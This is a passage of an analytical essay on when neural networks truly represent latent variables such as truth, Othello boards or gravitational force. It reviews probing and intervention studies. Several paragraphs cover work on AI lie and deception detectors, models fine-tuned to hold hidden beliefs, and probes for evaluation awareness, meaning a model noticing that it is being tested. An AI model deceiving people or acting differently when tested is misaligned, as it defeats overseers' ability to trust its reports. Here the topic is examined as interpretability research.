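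The argument against requiring misrepresentation is that misrepresentation doesn't explain failure by itself. A traveller who holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while a driver whose map is right only about the highways can navigate successfully by staying on them. Yetman adds that knowledge is a representational state that can't be false, since nobody can know something untrue.

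The maps count against Harding's first version, which attributed a network's failure on an input "precisely" to misrepresentation. The revised version says only that misrepresentation is one source of failure and typically makes performance worse. But the criterion itself requires only that a state could be wrong, and both maps meet it. The second map's errors about the side streets show that a map can be wrong whether or not the error affects the driver. Knowledge is not a clear exception either, because although a false belief doesn't count as knowledge, a belief that does count is still the kind of state that can be false.

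Yetman's second map reveals a weakness in Harding's test. Correcting the map's side streets wouldn't improve a trip along the highways, so the test would miss those errors. Similarly, a network's internal state may be wrong even if correcting it leaves the output unchanged.

If a state can't be wrong, it is also harder to say which feature it represents. The faulty unit carries information about both XOR and OR, which differ only on (1, 1), so deciding which one it represents means deciding whether its value there is a mistake. Yetman doesn't try to settle what language models represent, but the objection to tying representation to one task is more persuasive. A map of Toronto helps to explain trips between any two points in the city, and a network's representation of the board should similarly help to explain how it performs on several tasks.

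### Content from function

An influential answer to Fodor's problem is that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. Philosophers call this approach teleosemantics, and Landau and Keren associate it especially with Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske. Only some of a thing's effects are its functions. A heart pumps blood and makes a sound, but animals have hearts because pumping kept their ancestors alive, so the heart's function is to pump. Similarly, if a brain state evolved because it helped animals respond to dogs, it represents dogs, and it is wrong when a horse triggers it.

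This account makes content depend on a history of selection. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and creating an exact duplicate of a person. The duplicate would behave like the original, but on this account its states would have no content because they have no such history. Nicholas Shea accepts this for the first moments, but argues that the duplicate's states would acquire content as it learned from success and failure. On Shea's view, then, learning can give states content without evolution, as it must if a neural network's states are to have any.

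Training could have given the Z unit in Network 3 a function. On the training inputs, the unit was 1 when the bits differed, and the output copied it. This lowered the loss, so training kept the weights that compute the unit's value and those that pass it to the output. The unit's function would then be to indicate whether the bits differ. If a later fault makes its value stop matching the bits, the unit is wrong even if no one has stipulated a task.

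How later parts of the network use a state also matters for what it represents. Baker and colleagues describe neurons in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch next to a dark one. Such a neuron carries information about edges in the image, boundaries between objects, and elements of texture. If the areas that receive its signals use them to tell objects apart, that is a reason to say the neuron represents boundaries.

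The account is harder to apply to language models, because developers train them in stages with different objectives. Harding also finds it unclear whether learning from examples in a prompt should count. Training also can't favor one property over another if the two always match in the training data. If Network 3's training data had left out the input (1, 1), units for XOR and for OR would have produced the same loss. A value of 1 on that input would then be neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. Harding accepts that when properties always match in training and no intervention can separate them, it may be indeterminate which one a network represents. Some philosophers go further and treat content as only an interpretation that researchers add to a mechanism.

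### Truth probes and the word "not"

Truth is a hard case because many other properties correlate with it. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested two early truth probes on LLaMA 30B. Azaria and Mitchell had trained one on labelled statements such as "Paris is the capital of France", without any negated ones. This probe was over 80% accurate on a dataset of common facts, but its accuracy fell to 40–60% when negated statements were added, even if it had been trained on negated statements about other subjects.

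Burns and colleagues trained the other probe without labels. They searched for a direction that gives opposite values to a statement and its negation, as truth does, but their probe also failed on rephrased negations. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that, on ordinary facts, too many other properties also give opposite values to a statement and its negation, including "most Westerners believe this".

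A later analysis, *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), helps to explain the failure on negations. It uses two directions: $t_G$, which separates true from false statements in general, and $t_P$, which does so in opposite ways for affirmative and negated statements. A simple model of the activation is

$$h = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P,$$

where $\mu$ is an average, $\tau$ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $p$ is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. Subtracting the average activation for false affirmative statements from the average for true ones gives the direction $t_G + t_P$, up to a factor of 2. For negated statements, the difference is $2(t_G - t_P)$. Along the first direction, true negated statements therefore score higher than false ones by

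$$2(t_G + t_P)^\top(t_G - t_P) = 2\left(\|t_G\|^2 - \|t_P\|^2\right).$$

The probe labels negated statements backwards if $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$, and can't tell true negated statements from false ones if the two are the same length. At layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 0.38 of the variation related to truth and $t_G$ only about 0.1, but by the middle layers $t_G$ explained more. *Truth is universal*, which introduced the two directions, reports 94% accuracy on simple true and false statements.

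### Truth or likely text

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) trained probes on statements together with their negations, and the probes transferred to other subjects in ways that wording alone can't explain. The paper also tested whether the direction affects Llama-2's output. The model was given a few labelled examples and then a new statement to label TRUE or FALSE, such as "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'". Marks and Tegmark took the difference between the model's average activations on true and false statements, then added it at the end of each false statement and subtracted it at the end of each true one. An effect of 0 means the model's answer didn't change. An effect of 1 means it labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it normally labels true ones, or labelled true statements FALSE as confidently as it normally labels false ones.

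| Source of the vector | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements about cities and their negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The second vector came from text that makes no factual claims and ends in a likely or an unlikely word. It tests whether the model tracks only how probable a statement is as text. The probes give good evidence that the model tracks more than that. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most probable country is France, which makes the statement false. For negated translations, truth and log-probability had a correlation of −0.89, and probes trained on likely text did worse than chance on data like this.

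The interventions are weaker evidence because Marks and Tegmark ran them only on plain translations, where truth and log-probability had a correlation of 0.95. A vector for likelihood should work well there, as this one did. Repeating the interventions on negated statements would show whether the vector represents truth or likelihood. If it represents likelihood, using it to make a negated statement seem more likely should make the model more inclined to call that statement false.

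### Truth or common belief

Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple, uncontroversial statements can't separate truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable". Adding controversial statements would not be enough to settle which of these a network represents. Suppose a probe classifies the network's state as "true" for a popular myth. The state could correctly represent the myth as commonly believed, or mistakenly represent it as true. The activation is the same in both cases, so no probe can tell them apart on that statement.

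If a state's function determines what it is about, then what it is about depends on why training favoured it. Language models first learn to predict what people write, including their mistakes, so a state that tracks common belief would be useful. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes the encoded property as consistency with most examples in the training data. Later training that rewards correct answers could favour a state that tracks truth instead, but only where truth differs from common belief.

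A researcher could help determine whether a state represents truth or common belief by shifting the state for a myth, then asking the model both whether the claim is true and whether most people believe it. A state for truth should change the first answer much more than the second, and a state for common belief should do the opposite.

### Truth or what this speaker would say

Language models also play characters, so a state might track what the current character would assert. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight existing probes they tested failed, especially at separating correct from incorrect answers given by the same character. The probes that failed may be tracking the character's beliefs, or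 some other property that correlated with truth in their training data.

The right reading of a state is also unclear. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that a prompt sometimes changes what a model believes rather than making it lie. If a model plays a conspiracy theorist and an internal state marks the theory as true, the state could be wrong about the world, right about what the character believes, or right about what the model now believes.

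Fine-tuning can change the reading too. *Social Priors* (2026) trained models on texts describing one of four "worlds", each with its own version of certain claims. A truth direction fitted to the original model, Qwen3-32B, still separated ordinary true and false statements in all 15 models tested. Negating the claims about the worlds lowered the readings for a model's own world and raised those for the other three, in all 12 cases the researchers could test. So the direction follows what a model has learned to accept. This is equally consistent with a state that represents truth and can be wrong, and with a state that represents what the model's training texts say.

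In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs and checked those beliefs against the models' written reasoning. Lie detectors based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that had only been told to lie. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

### Criteria for belief

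*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for a state that plays the role of belief. Each is a matter of degree.

- Accuracy: the state is mostly right about claims where we expect the model to know the answer.
- Coherence: it respects logic and survives rephrasing. If it reads "true" for "the cup is to the right of the dog", it should also do so for "the dog is to the left of the cup".
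- Uniformity: the same method of reading it works across subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it as one relies on a belief. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for staying dry. If a researcher shifts its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, it should recommend something else.

The truth probes show why one criterion is not enough. Azaria and Mitchell selected their probe for accuracy, and Burns and colleagues selected theirs for coherence, but both probes failed on negations. Marks and Tegmark's results are weak evidence against uniformity, because the truth directions for plain and negated statements sometimes differed.

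Herrmann and Levinstein consider Harding's misrepresentation criterion redundant here, because any state that represents truth can assign a claim the wrong truth value. This is correct once we know that the state represents truth, but under the rival interpretations it represents something else. On settled facts, a state that represents "accepted by scientists" could meet all four criteria, and the model would give the same advice about taking an umbrella. The criteria can rule out this interpretation only on claims where scientific opinion and truth differ, and researchers are least likely to know the right labels for those claims.

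### Directions that depend on their prompts

A probe's direction can also reflect the wording of its examples. In August 2026, *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* tested this for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. Researchers usually compute this direction by subtracting the average activation on prompts that resemble ordinary use from the average on prompts that announce a test, the same method Marks and Tegmark used for truth. The study used six versions of each kind of prompt, combined them in all 36 pairings, and kept the task text identical.

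Two directions built from the same pair of prompts but with different tasks had an average cosine similarity of 0.9995. Two built from different pairs of prompts had a similarity of 0.3749, an angle of about 68°. Of the variation in the directions, 27.3% was common to all the prompts. The rest came mostly from the wording of the test prompts (39.9%) and of the ordinary ones (31.5%).

The choice of prompt could also reverse the apparent effect of model size. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between model size and awareness score was +0.94 with one version of the ordinary prompt and −0.82 with another. Differences between models accounted for just 0.8% of the variance in the scores. Using more test questions hardly helped, because different prompts ranked the models differently. By the study's estimate, a fair comparison needs at least nine pairs of prompts, even on generous assumptions.

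These numbers show that a direction from one pair of prompts mostly reflects its wording. Models may still have a state for being tested, since the directions had something in common. The study did not test truth directions. The truth direction in *Social Priors* came from four kinds of statement and had a median AUROC of 0.96 on new ones, so it can't depend entirely on the wording of one kind. But in one layer of Llama-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark found that the directions for plain and negated statements about cities were roughly perpendicular, so a researcher using only the plain statements would have found a different "truth direction" from one using only the negated ones.

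## When a latent variable is only a useful fiction

A latent variable is an explanatory fiction when it describes a network's behaviour well but the network has no internal state for it. This is different from a network having an internal state for truth that is wrong about a particular statement.

Imagine a planet on a circular orbit that an astronomer observes six times per orbit. If $r_t$ is its position relative to the sun at observation $t$, then

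$$r_{t+1} = r_t - r_{t-1}.$$

From the positions $(1, 0)$ and $(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2})$, for instance, the rule gives $(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2})$, which is another sixth of the way round. A program that does this subtraction predicts every such orbit perfectly. Calculating the sun's pull at each step would give the same predictions, so Newton's law of gravity describes the program's output. But the program never calculates a force. If the sun lost half its mass, a predictor that calculated forces could allow for the change, but this program could not, because nothing in it corresponds to the sun's pull.

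### Summaries and hypotheses

Psychologists had a similar problem with terms like "drive" and "habit strength", which they used to explain how animals learn. MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948), in *On a Distinction Between Hypothetical Constructs and Intervening Variables*, divided such terms into two kinds. An intervening variable only summarises relations among observations. The electrical resistance of a wire, for example, summarises how much current a given voltage will produce. A hypothetical construct, such as the electron, is something unobserved that must exist for the theory to be true.

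One of their examples is an equation for habit strength by the psychologist Clark Hull:

$$H = M\,(1-e^{-kw})\,e^{-jt}\,e^{-ut'}\,(1-e^{-iN}).$$

Here $N$ is the number of rewards the animal has received, $w$ is their size, $t$ is their delay, and $t'$ is the time between the stimulus and the response. The other letters are constants. The experimenter can measure all four variables on the right, so asking whether habit strength exists is just asking whether the equation predicts behaviour correctly. MacCorquodale and Meehl point out that a psychologist could define 15 equivalent sets of intervening variables by grouping the terms differently.

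If a psychologist adds that habit strength is a state of the nervous system, the term acquires what MacCorquodale and Meehl call "surplus meaning". The equation containing habit strength could then be right even if the claim about the nervous system is false. They complain that theorists often make this change without saying so. Psychoanalysts, for example, introduced libido as a general name for sexual needs, but later explained behaviour by saying that libido flows and gets dammed up, which would require pipes that the nervous system doesn't have.

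A claim about a neural network can shift from summarising its outputs to describing its internal workings. Xie and colleagues' theorem about in-context learning holds for any perfect predictor, so the task probabilities in the theorem may only summarise the model's outputs. If we say the model computes these probabilities internally, we are proposing a hypothetical construct, which needs evidence from the activations.

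Psychologists use latent variables such as general intelligence to explain why people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. They treat the sum of a person's weighted scores as an estimate of the latent variable. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, argue that this practice is hard to justify unless the variable is real. But they add that a variable can explain differences between people without describing anything that happens inside each of them.

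Suppose that people at John's level of intelligence have a 70% chance of answering a question correctly. This could mean that each of them has a 70% chance, or that 70% of them will certainly get it right and the other 30% will certainly get it wrong. In the second case, the 70% describes the group but no individual in it. To tell the two cases apart, an experimenter would have to ask John the same question many times and wipe his memory after each attempt. Philosophers and psychologists still disagree about what follows. Weinberger argued in 2015 that a latent variable can be a cause only if it is a cause within each person. In his reply, *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom credits Weinberger with showing how strong the assumptions behind these models are.

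Researchers can restore a neural network to the same state and run it again as often as they like, so they can test whether a variable describes a single network or only an average over many.

### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

The best-known evidence that a network can predict well without representing the expected variable comes from simulated solar systems. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 10 million sequences, each listing the positions of the planets in one solar system at regular intervals. Its predictions on new solar systems had an $R^2$ above 0.9999. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from predicting that the planets don't move.

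Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network (trained it further on a small new dataset) to predict the gravitational force on each planet. For the planets of our solar system, they gave it the true force at 1% of the points, and it predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it on about 10,000 solar systems to predict only the strength of the force. To find the law these predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. The true law is $F \propto m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun and $r$ is the distance between them.

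| Sample of predictions | Formula found |
|---|---|
| 1 | $F \propto \dfrac{r\,[1.45+\sin(1/\sin(r-0.24))]}{1+m_2 r}$ |
| 2 | $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $F \propto \cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $F \propto \sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $F \propto \cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. When Vafa and colleagues instead gave a simple predictor the true masses, positions and velocities, symbolic regression found the correct law in all five samples.

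They conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The results clearly show that its predictions didn't follow Newton's law, but they are weaker evidence that it uses several laws. All five samples were drawn at random from one network's predictions on the same test set. If those predictions fit no simple formula, the search could easily return a different, poorly fitting formula for each sample.

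The network may also have lacked information it needed. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but the mass hardly affects the planet's own orbit, so it is almost impossible to infer from its positions. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this. For our solar system, they rescaled the forces on each planet so that the largest was 1, which cancels the masses. When the network had to predict the strength of the force, they gave it two true values from each test sequence. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies whose masses came from the same range, and the formula was still wrong ($F \propto m_1/e^r$), so the missing masses can't explain the whole failure.

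### The inductive bias probe

Many different functions fit any small dataset, and a network's inductive bias is its tendency to learn some of them rather than others. Vafa and colleagues reason that a network that has learned a world model should generalise from a few examples according to the states of that world. Their inductive bias probe tests this without looking at activations. For Othello, where the state $\phi(x)$ is the board after a sequence of moves $x$, it works as follows:

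1. Give each board a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network to predict the label from the moves, using 100 examples.
3. Record its predictions $\hat{m}_D(x)$ for other sequences, where $D$ is the set of examples.
4. Repeat with 100 different datasets, and compare the predictions for pairs of sequences.

If the network generalises by board, two sequences that lead to the same board should get the same label, and two that lead to different boards should often get different ones. The two measures are

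$$\text{respecting state} = P\left[\hat{m}_D(x) = \hat{m}_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\right],$$

$$\text{distinguishing state} = 1 - P\left[\hat{m}_D(x) = \hat{m}_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \ne \phi(x')\right].$$

Both scores are necessary, because a network that gives every input the same label respects state perfectly but doesn't distinguish between states. Vafa and colleagues rescaled the scores so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. For orbits, where the states are continuous, they used linear functions of the state instead of random labels. The network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

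They also tested a "lattice", in which an agent on a line of five positions moves left, moves right or stays put. The untrained networks in the table started from random weights and were only fine-tuned.

| Network | Lattice: respecting | Lattice: distinguishing | Othello: respecting | Othello: distinguishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
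| LSTM (recurrent), untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM (recurrent), trained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

On the lattice, the scores were high with two positions and fell as Vafa and colleagues added more. On Othello, training on 20 million games made the transformer worse at distinguishing boards and no better at respecting them, even though its top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time. (On the lattice, all the networks predicted legal moves 100% of the time, but this means little, because staying put is always legal.)

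Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping boards by their legal moves. The Othello transformer scored 0.46 at distinguishing boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 at distinguishing boards with different ones, and all the other networks showed a similar gap. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves.

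### When fine-tuning misses a variable

A network can contain a variable and still not rely on it when it learns a new task, so these results can be consistent with the experiments in which researchers read the board from Othello-GPT and edited it. In the toy Network 3, the hidden layer holds $a$, $b$ and Z, and the output copies Z. If someone trains a new output on two examples, with the label 0 for the input (0, 0) and 1 for (0, 1), copying $b$ fits them as well as copying Z does. An output that copies $b$ will be the opposite of Z on the other two inputs. The network would then fail the test even though it has a Z unit and uses it for its original task.

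Vafa and colleagues also report results that suggest the Othello networks did learn about the board. They fine-tuned the networks on three new questions whose answers depend only on the board, such as which colour has more discs. The transformer already trained on moves answered that question with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for the untrained one. On whether Black has more discs in the top or the bottom half, the figures were 96.5% and 85.5%. Training on moves must have helped the transformer with these questions, although it had not improved its scores on the inductive bias probe.

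They argue that the probe predicts this kind of transfer, citing correlations of 0.46 to 0.97 between transfer performance and a ratio of the two scores (respecting state divided by one minus distinguishing state). But they give the correlations without their signs. Recalculating several of them from the published scores reproduces their sizes and shows that networks with higher ratios did worse on the new questions. Much of this negative relationship comes from an untrained recurrent network with an extreme ratio, so the data neither support the probe nor show that it is misleading.

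The scores also depend on the amount of fine-tuning. With 10 examples, the trained Othello transformer scored 0.86 for respecting state and 0.36 for distinguishing it. With 500 examples, it scored 0.58 and 0.85.

In a smaller experiment, language models also missed a relevant variable. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet at 450 times and the strength of the force at 10 of them, without saying that these numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions of the force at the other times were poor. All three models could state Newton's law if asked, but they failed to apply it here.

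Vafa and colleagues test behaviour because people use these networks as tools for new tasks, and a variable inside the network helps little if it doesn't affect how the network learns those tasks. The probe is a reasonable test of that. It also gives the same result whether a network stores discs as black and white or as "mine" and "theirs", because it only checks whether two boards are the same. But a low score can't show that the network doesn't represent the variable.

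### Kepler's variables in place of Newton's

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the forces were missing because the network's map of space was too poor for computing distances, which are needed to compute forces. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token, so the network started with no information about which intervals were next to each other. After training, a linear probe on the token vectors recovered the coordinates with an $R^2$ of only 0.86. Yet the network predicted positions almost perfectly, so it must have encoded them precisely in some form, perhaps a non-linear one.

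Liu and colleagues then trained transformers on the coordinates themselves, adding noise to the inputs so that small errors wouldn't build up. They varied how many past positions the network received and probed it for two sets of variables, one for the force and one for the shape of the orbit. The astronomer Johannes Kepler had found that shape to be an ellipse decades before Newton explained why.

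| Past positions visible | Force, $R^2$ of best linear probe | Shape of the ellipse, $R^2$ of best linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

They conclude that the network with a long memory fits an ellipse to the past and continues along it, while the network with a short memory calculates forces. The long-memory network also predicted more accurately, so the better predictor in this task was not the one that calculated forces.

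This is a plausible account of why a network might predict orbits well without Newton's variables. But the experiments used only probes, so they show which variables are accessible, not which ones the network uses. Some of the accessibility is also to be expected. For a short time step $\Delta t$, the acceleration of the planet is approximately

$$\frac{r_{t+1} - 2r_t + r_{t-1}}{\Delta t^2}.$$

If a layer holds the last two positions and an accurate prediction of the next, a linear probe can read the direction and components of the force from it, even if the network made its prediction without using the force. The magnitude of the force is not a linear function of these positions, so the probe's success on the magnitude is better evidence that the network computed it.

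The setup was also simpler than the original, with the sun's mass and the time between observations both fixed. Liu and colleagues didn't fine-tune their networks to predict forces. If a few fine-tuning examples were enough for the short-memory network to learn the inverse-square law but not for the long-memory one, that would support both their explanation and the method of Vafa and colleagues.

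### Fictions, glosses and real patterns

People who agree about these experiments may still disagree about what it takes for a representation to be real. Sprevak (2013), in *Fictionalism about Neural Representations*, considers the view that scientists' talk of representations in the brain is a useful fiction. On this view, a neuroscientist can keep saying that some cells represent a face without having to explain how cells can be about anything. Sprevak argues that the view still needs that explanation, and that fictional representations can't explain what cognitive science uses representations to explain.

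The second objection matters more here. If a mouse gets home because its brain represents the route, that representation must exist. Downey (2018), in *Predictive processing and the representation wars*, replies that representations can be indispensable to scientists' explanations without existing. The objection and the reply could both be partly right, as in the case of the program that predicts circular orbits. Gravity keeps the planet on its circle, which explains why the program's rule works. But gravity doesn't explain how the program gets its answer, because the program never calculates gravity.

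Egan (2020), in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, argues instead that the internal states are real but what they are about is not part of the scientific theory. Suppose the physical states of a device correspond to numbers, and the states for 2 and 3 together cause the state for 5. The scientific theory is that the device adds. Saying that the numbers stand for distances walked is a "gloss", which connects the calculation to the ability we want to explain. On this view, "this disc is mine" would be a gloss on a vector in Othello-GPT. There must still be a state for the gloss to describe, and the orbit program has no such state for force.

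The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that a description could be true of a system without matching any of its parts. His example was a chess program that, according to a rival program's designer, "thinks it should get its queen out early". The description was accurate and helped predict the program's moves, but the code contained no such rule. The tendency came from many other rules working together. Dennett called regularities like this real patterns. To him, a pattern is real rather than a mere fiction if it allows a shorter description of the data than listing every detail.

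Futrell and Mahowald (2026) apply this idea to grammar in language models in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, a reply to 25 commentaries on their earlier article. They regard the structures in linguistic theory as real patterns that help to explain the behaviour of both brains and language models. Some commentators object that humanlike behaviour shows what a model computes but not how. Futrell and Mahowald answer that researchers have also used probes and interventions to find hierarchical structure inside the models. They accept that a model's analysis of a sentence can be wrong and may not match any particular theory of syntax.

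One of their examples shows why a good summary of some behaviour may not be enough. To turn "the bird can fly" into a question, a network could front the first auxiliary verb (a rule based on word order) or the main clause's auxiliary (a hierarchical rule). Both rules give "can the bird fly?". For "the bird that can sing is hungry", only the hierarchical rule gives the correct "is the bird that can sing hungry?". Recurrent networks in a 2018 study learned the word-order rule. Networks in a later study, trained on the same data with a more realistic objective, learned the hierarchical rule. On simple sentences, the hierarchical rule summarises the behaviour of both kinds of network equally well, but it is a real pattern only in the later study's networks.

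In *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, Richmond defends a form of realism that doesn't need a definition of representation. He argues that when neuroscientists say the brain represents something, they are using the structure of the environment as a model of the brain. His clearest example is the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device that calculated the movements of the sun and moon. Researchers describe its gears in terms of those movements, and the description is correct if the gears are related to each other in the way it implies. The view differs from fictionalism because such a description makes a claim about causes inside the device that can be false, even though Richmond thinks scientists can ignore what representation is.

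He also calls an explanation weakly representational if it uses the environment to describe only a system's inputs and outputs, and thoroughly representational if it also describes the steps in between. This distinction is useful for networks. Force describes the inputs and outputs of the orbit program but none of its steps. In Othello-GPT, the board describes a step, because changing a disc in the network's internal board changes the legal moves that the later layers predict.

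### Signs that a variable is more than a fiction

An identifiable internal state, whether or not it is a single unit, is an obvious but insufficient sign that a network represents a latent variable. Network 2 has a unit that tracks Z perfectly, but Z does not help explain the network's output.

Changing the state provides better evidence if it has effects that researchers didn't use to find the state. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) describes an experiment that edited a language model's stored fact about the Eiffel Tower to place it in Berlin. Afterwards, the model also wrote that people walking to the tower pass the Brandenburg Gate. Budding contrasts this with merely conforming to a rule. A network that tells cats from dogs conforms to a rule about pointed and floppy ears, but it may equally conform to one about pupil shape.

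Interventions can mislead too. If the alignment map is complicated enough, a circuit can pass every swap test for a variable it never uses, because the map itself computes the variable. Even when the map is simple, philosophers disagree about how much interventions show. Drayson (2025), in *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*, rejects the argument that representations are as real as neurons because neuroscientists observe and manipulate them in the laboratory. Richmond adds that manipulating something proves that it exists but doesn't prove that it has the property we had in mind. For a network, this means that a successful edit shows that the edited direction is real and has effects, but researchers still need to show that those effects are the ones Z predicts.

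Transfer to new tasks is informative only in comparison with an untrained network. When Vafa and colleagues tested whether Black had more discs along the edges, the trained transformer was 99.6% accurate, but an untrained one reached 96.7% after the same fine-tuning, so the high accuracy is weak evidence that the trained transformer had learned the board. The 20-point gap between them in predicting which colour has more discs is much better evidence. Failure to transfer is harder to interpret, because fine-tuning may have found an easier feature.

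A network's mistakes can also be evidence of what it represents. People sometimes see faces in electrical outlets, and Richmond notes that researchers learn from such errors how the brain recognises faces. However, a description can predict errors as well as successes even when the variable it names is a fiction. Dennett's chess program would keep losing games by exposing its queen, as the description predicts, even if no state inside it represented the rule. Errors are stronger evidence when researchers can trace them to a specific state that has the wrong value, and correcting that state corrects the output.

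Finally, the variable should do better than rival variables. Liu and colleagues compared forces with ellipses, which is more informative than a high score for either one alone. But the variable that scores best may only be the best that anyone has tried. In the study by Riechers and colleagues, that would have been a finite classical model if nobody had thought of a qubit.

Some rival hypotheses also make the same predictions in every situation researchers have tested. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, give the example of believing a claim and merely accepting it, as a lawyer might accept a client's innocence for a trial. Both states guide what someone says, and both are fairly consistent, so a probe trained on true and false statements could succeed on either. Philosophers distinguish them by saying that belief follows the evidence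 and stays the same across contexts, while acceptance also depends on what is at stake. Friedman and Duede therefore recommend varying the evidence and the stakes separately and observing the model's behavior. If its answers change with the stakes when the evidence is the same, "belief" is the wrong description of its state, even if a probe can read that state accurately.
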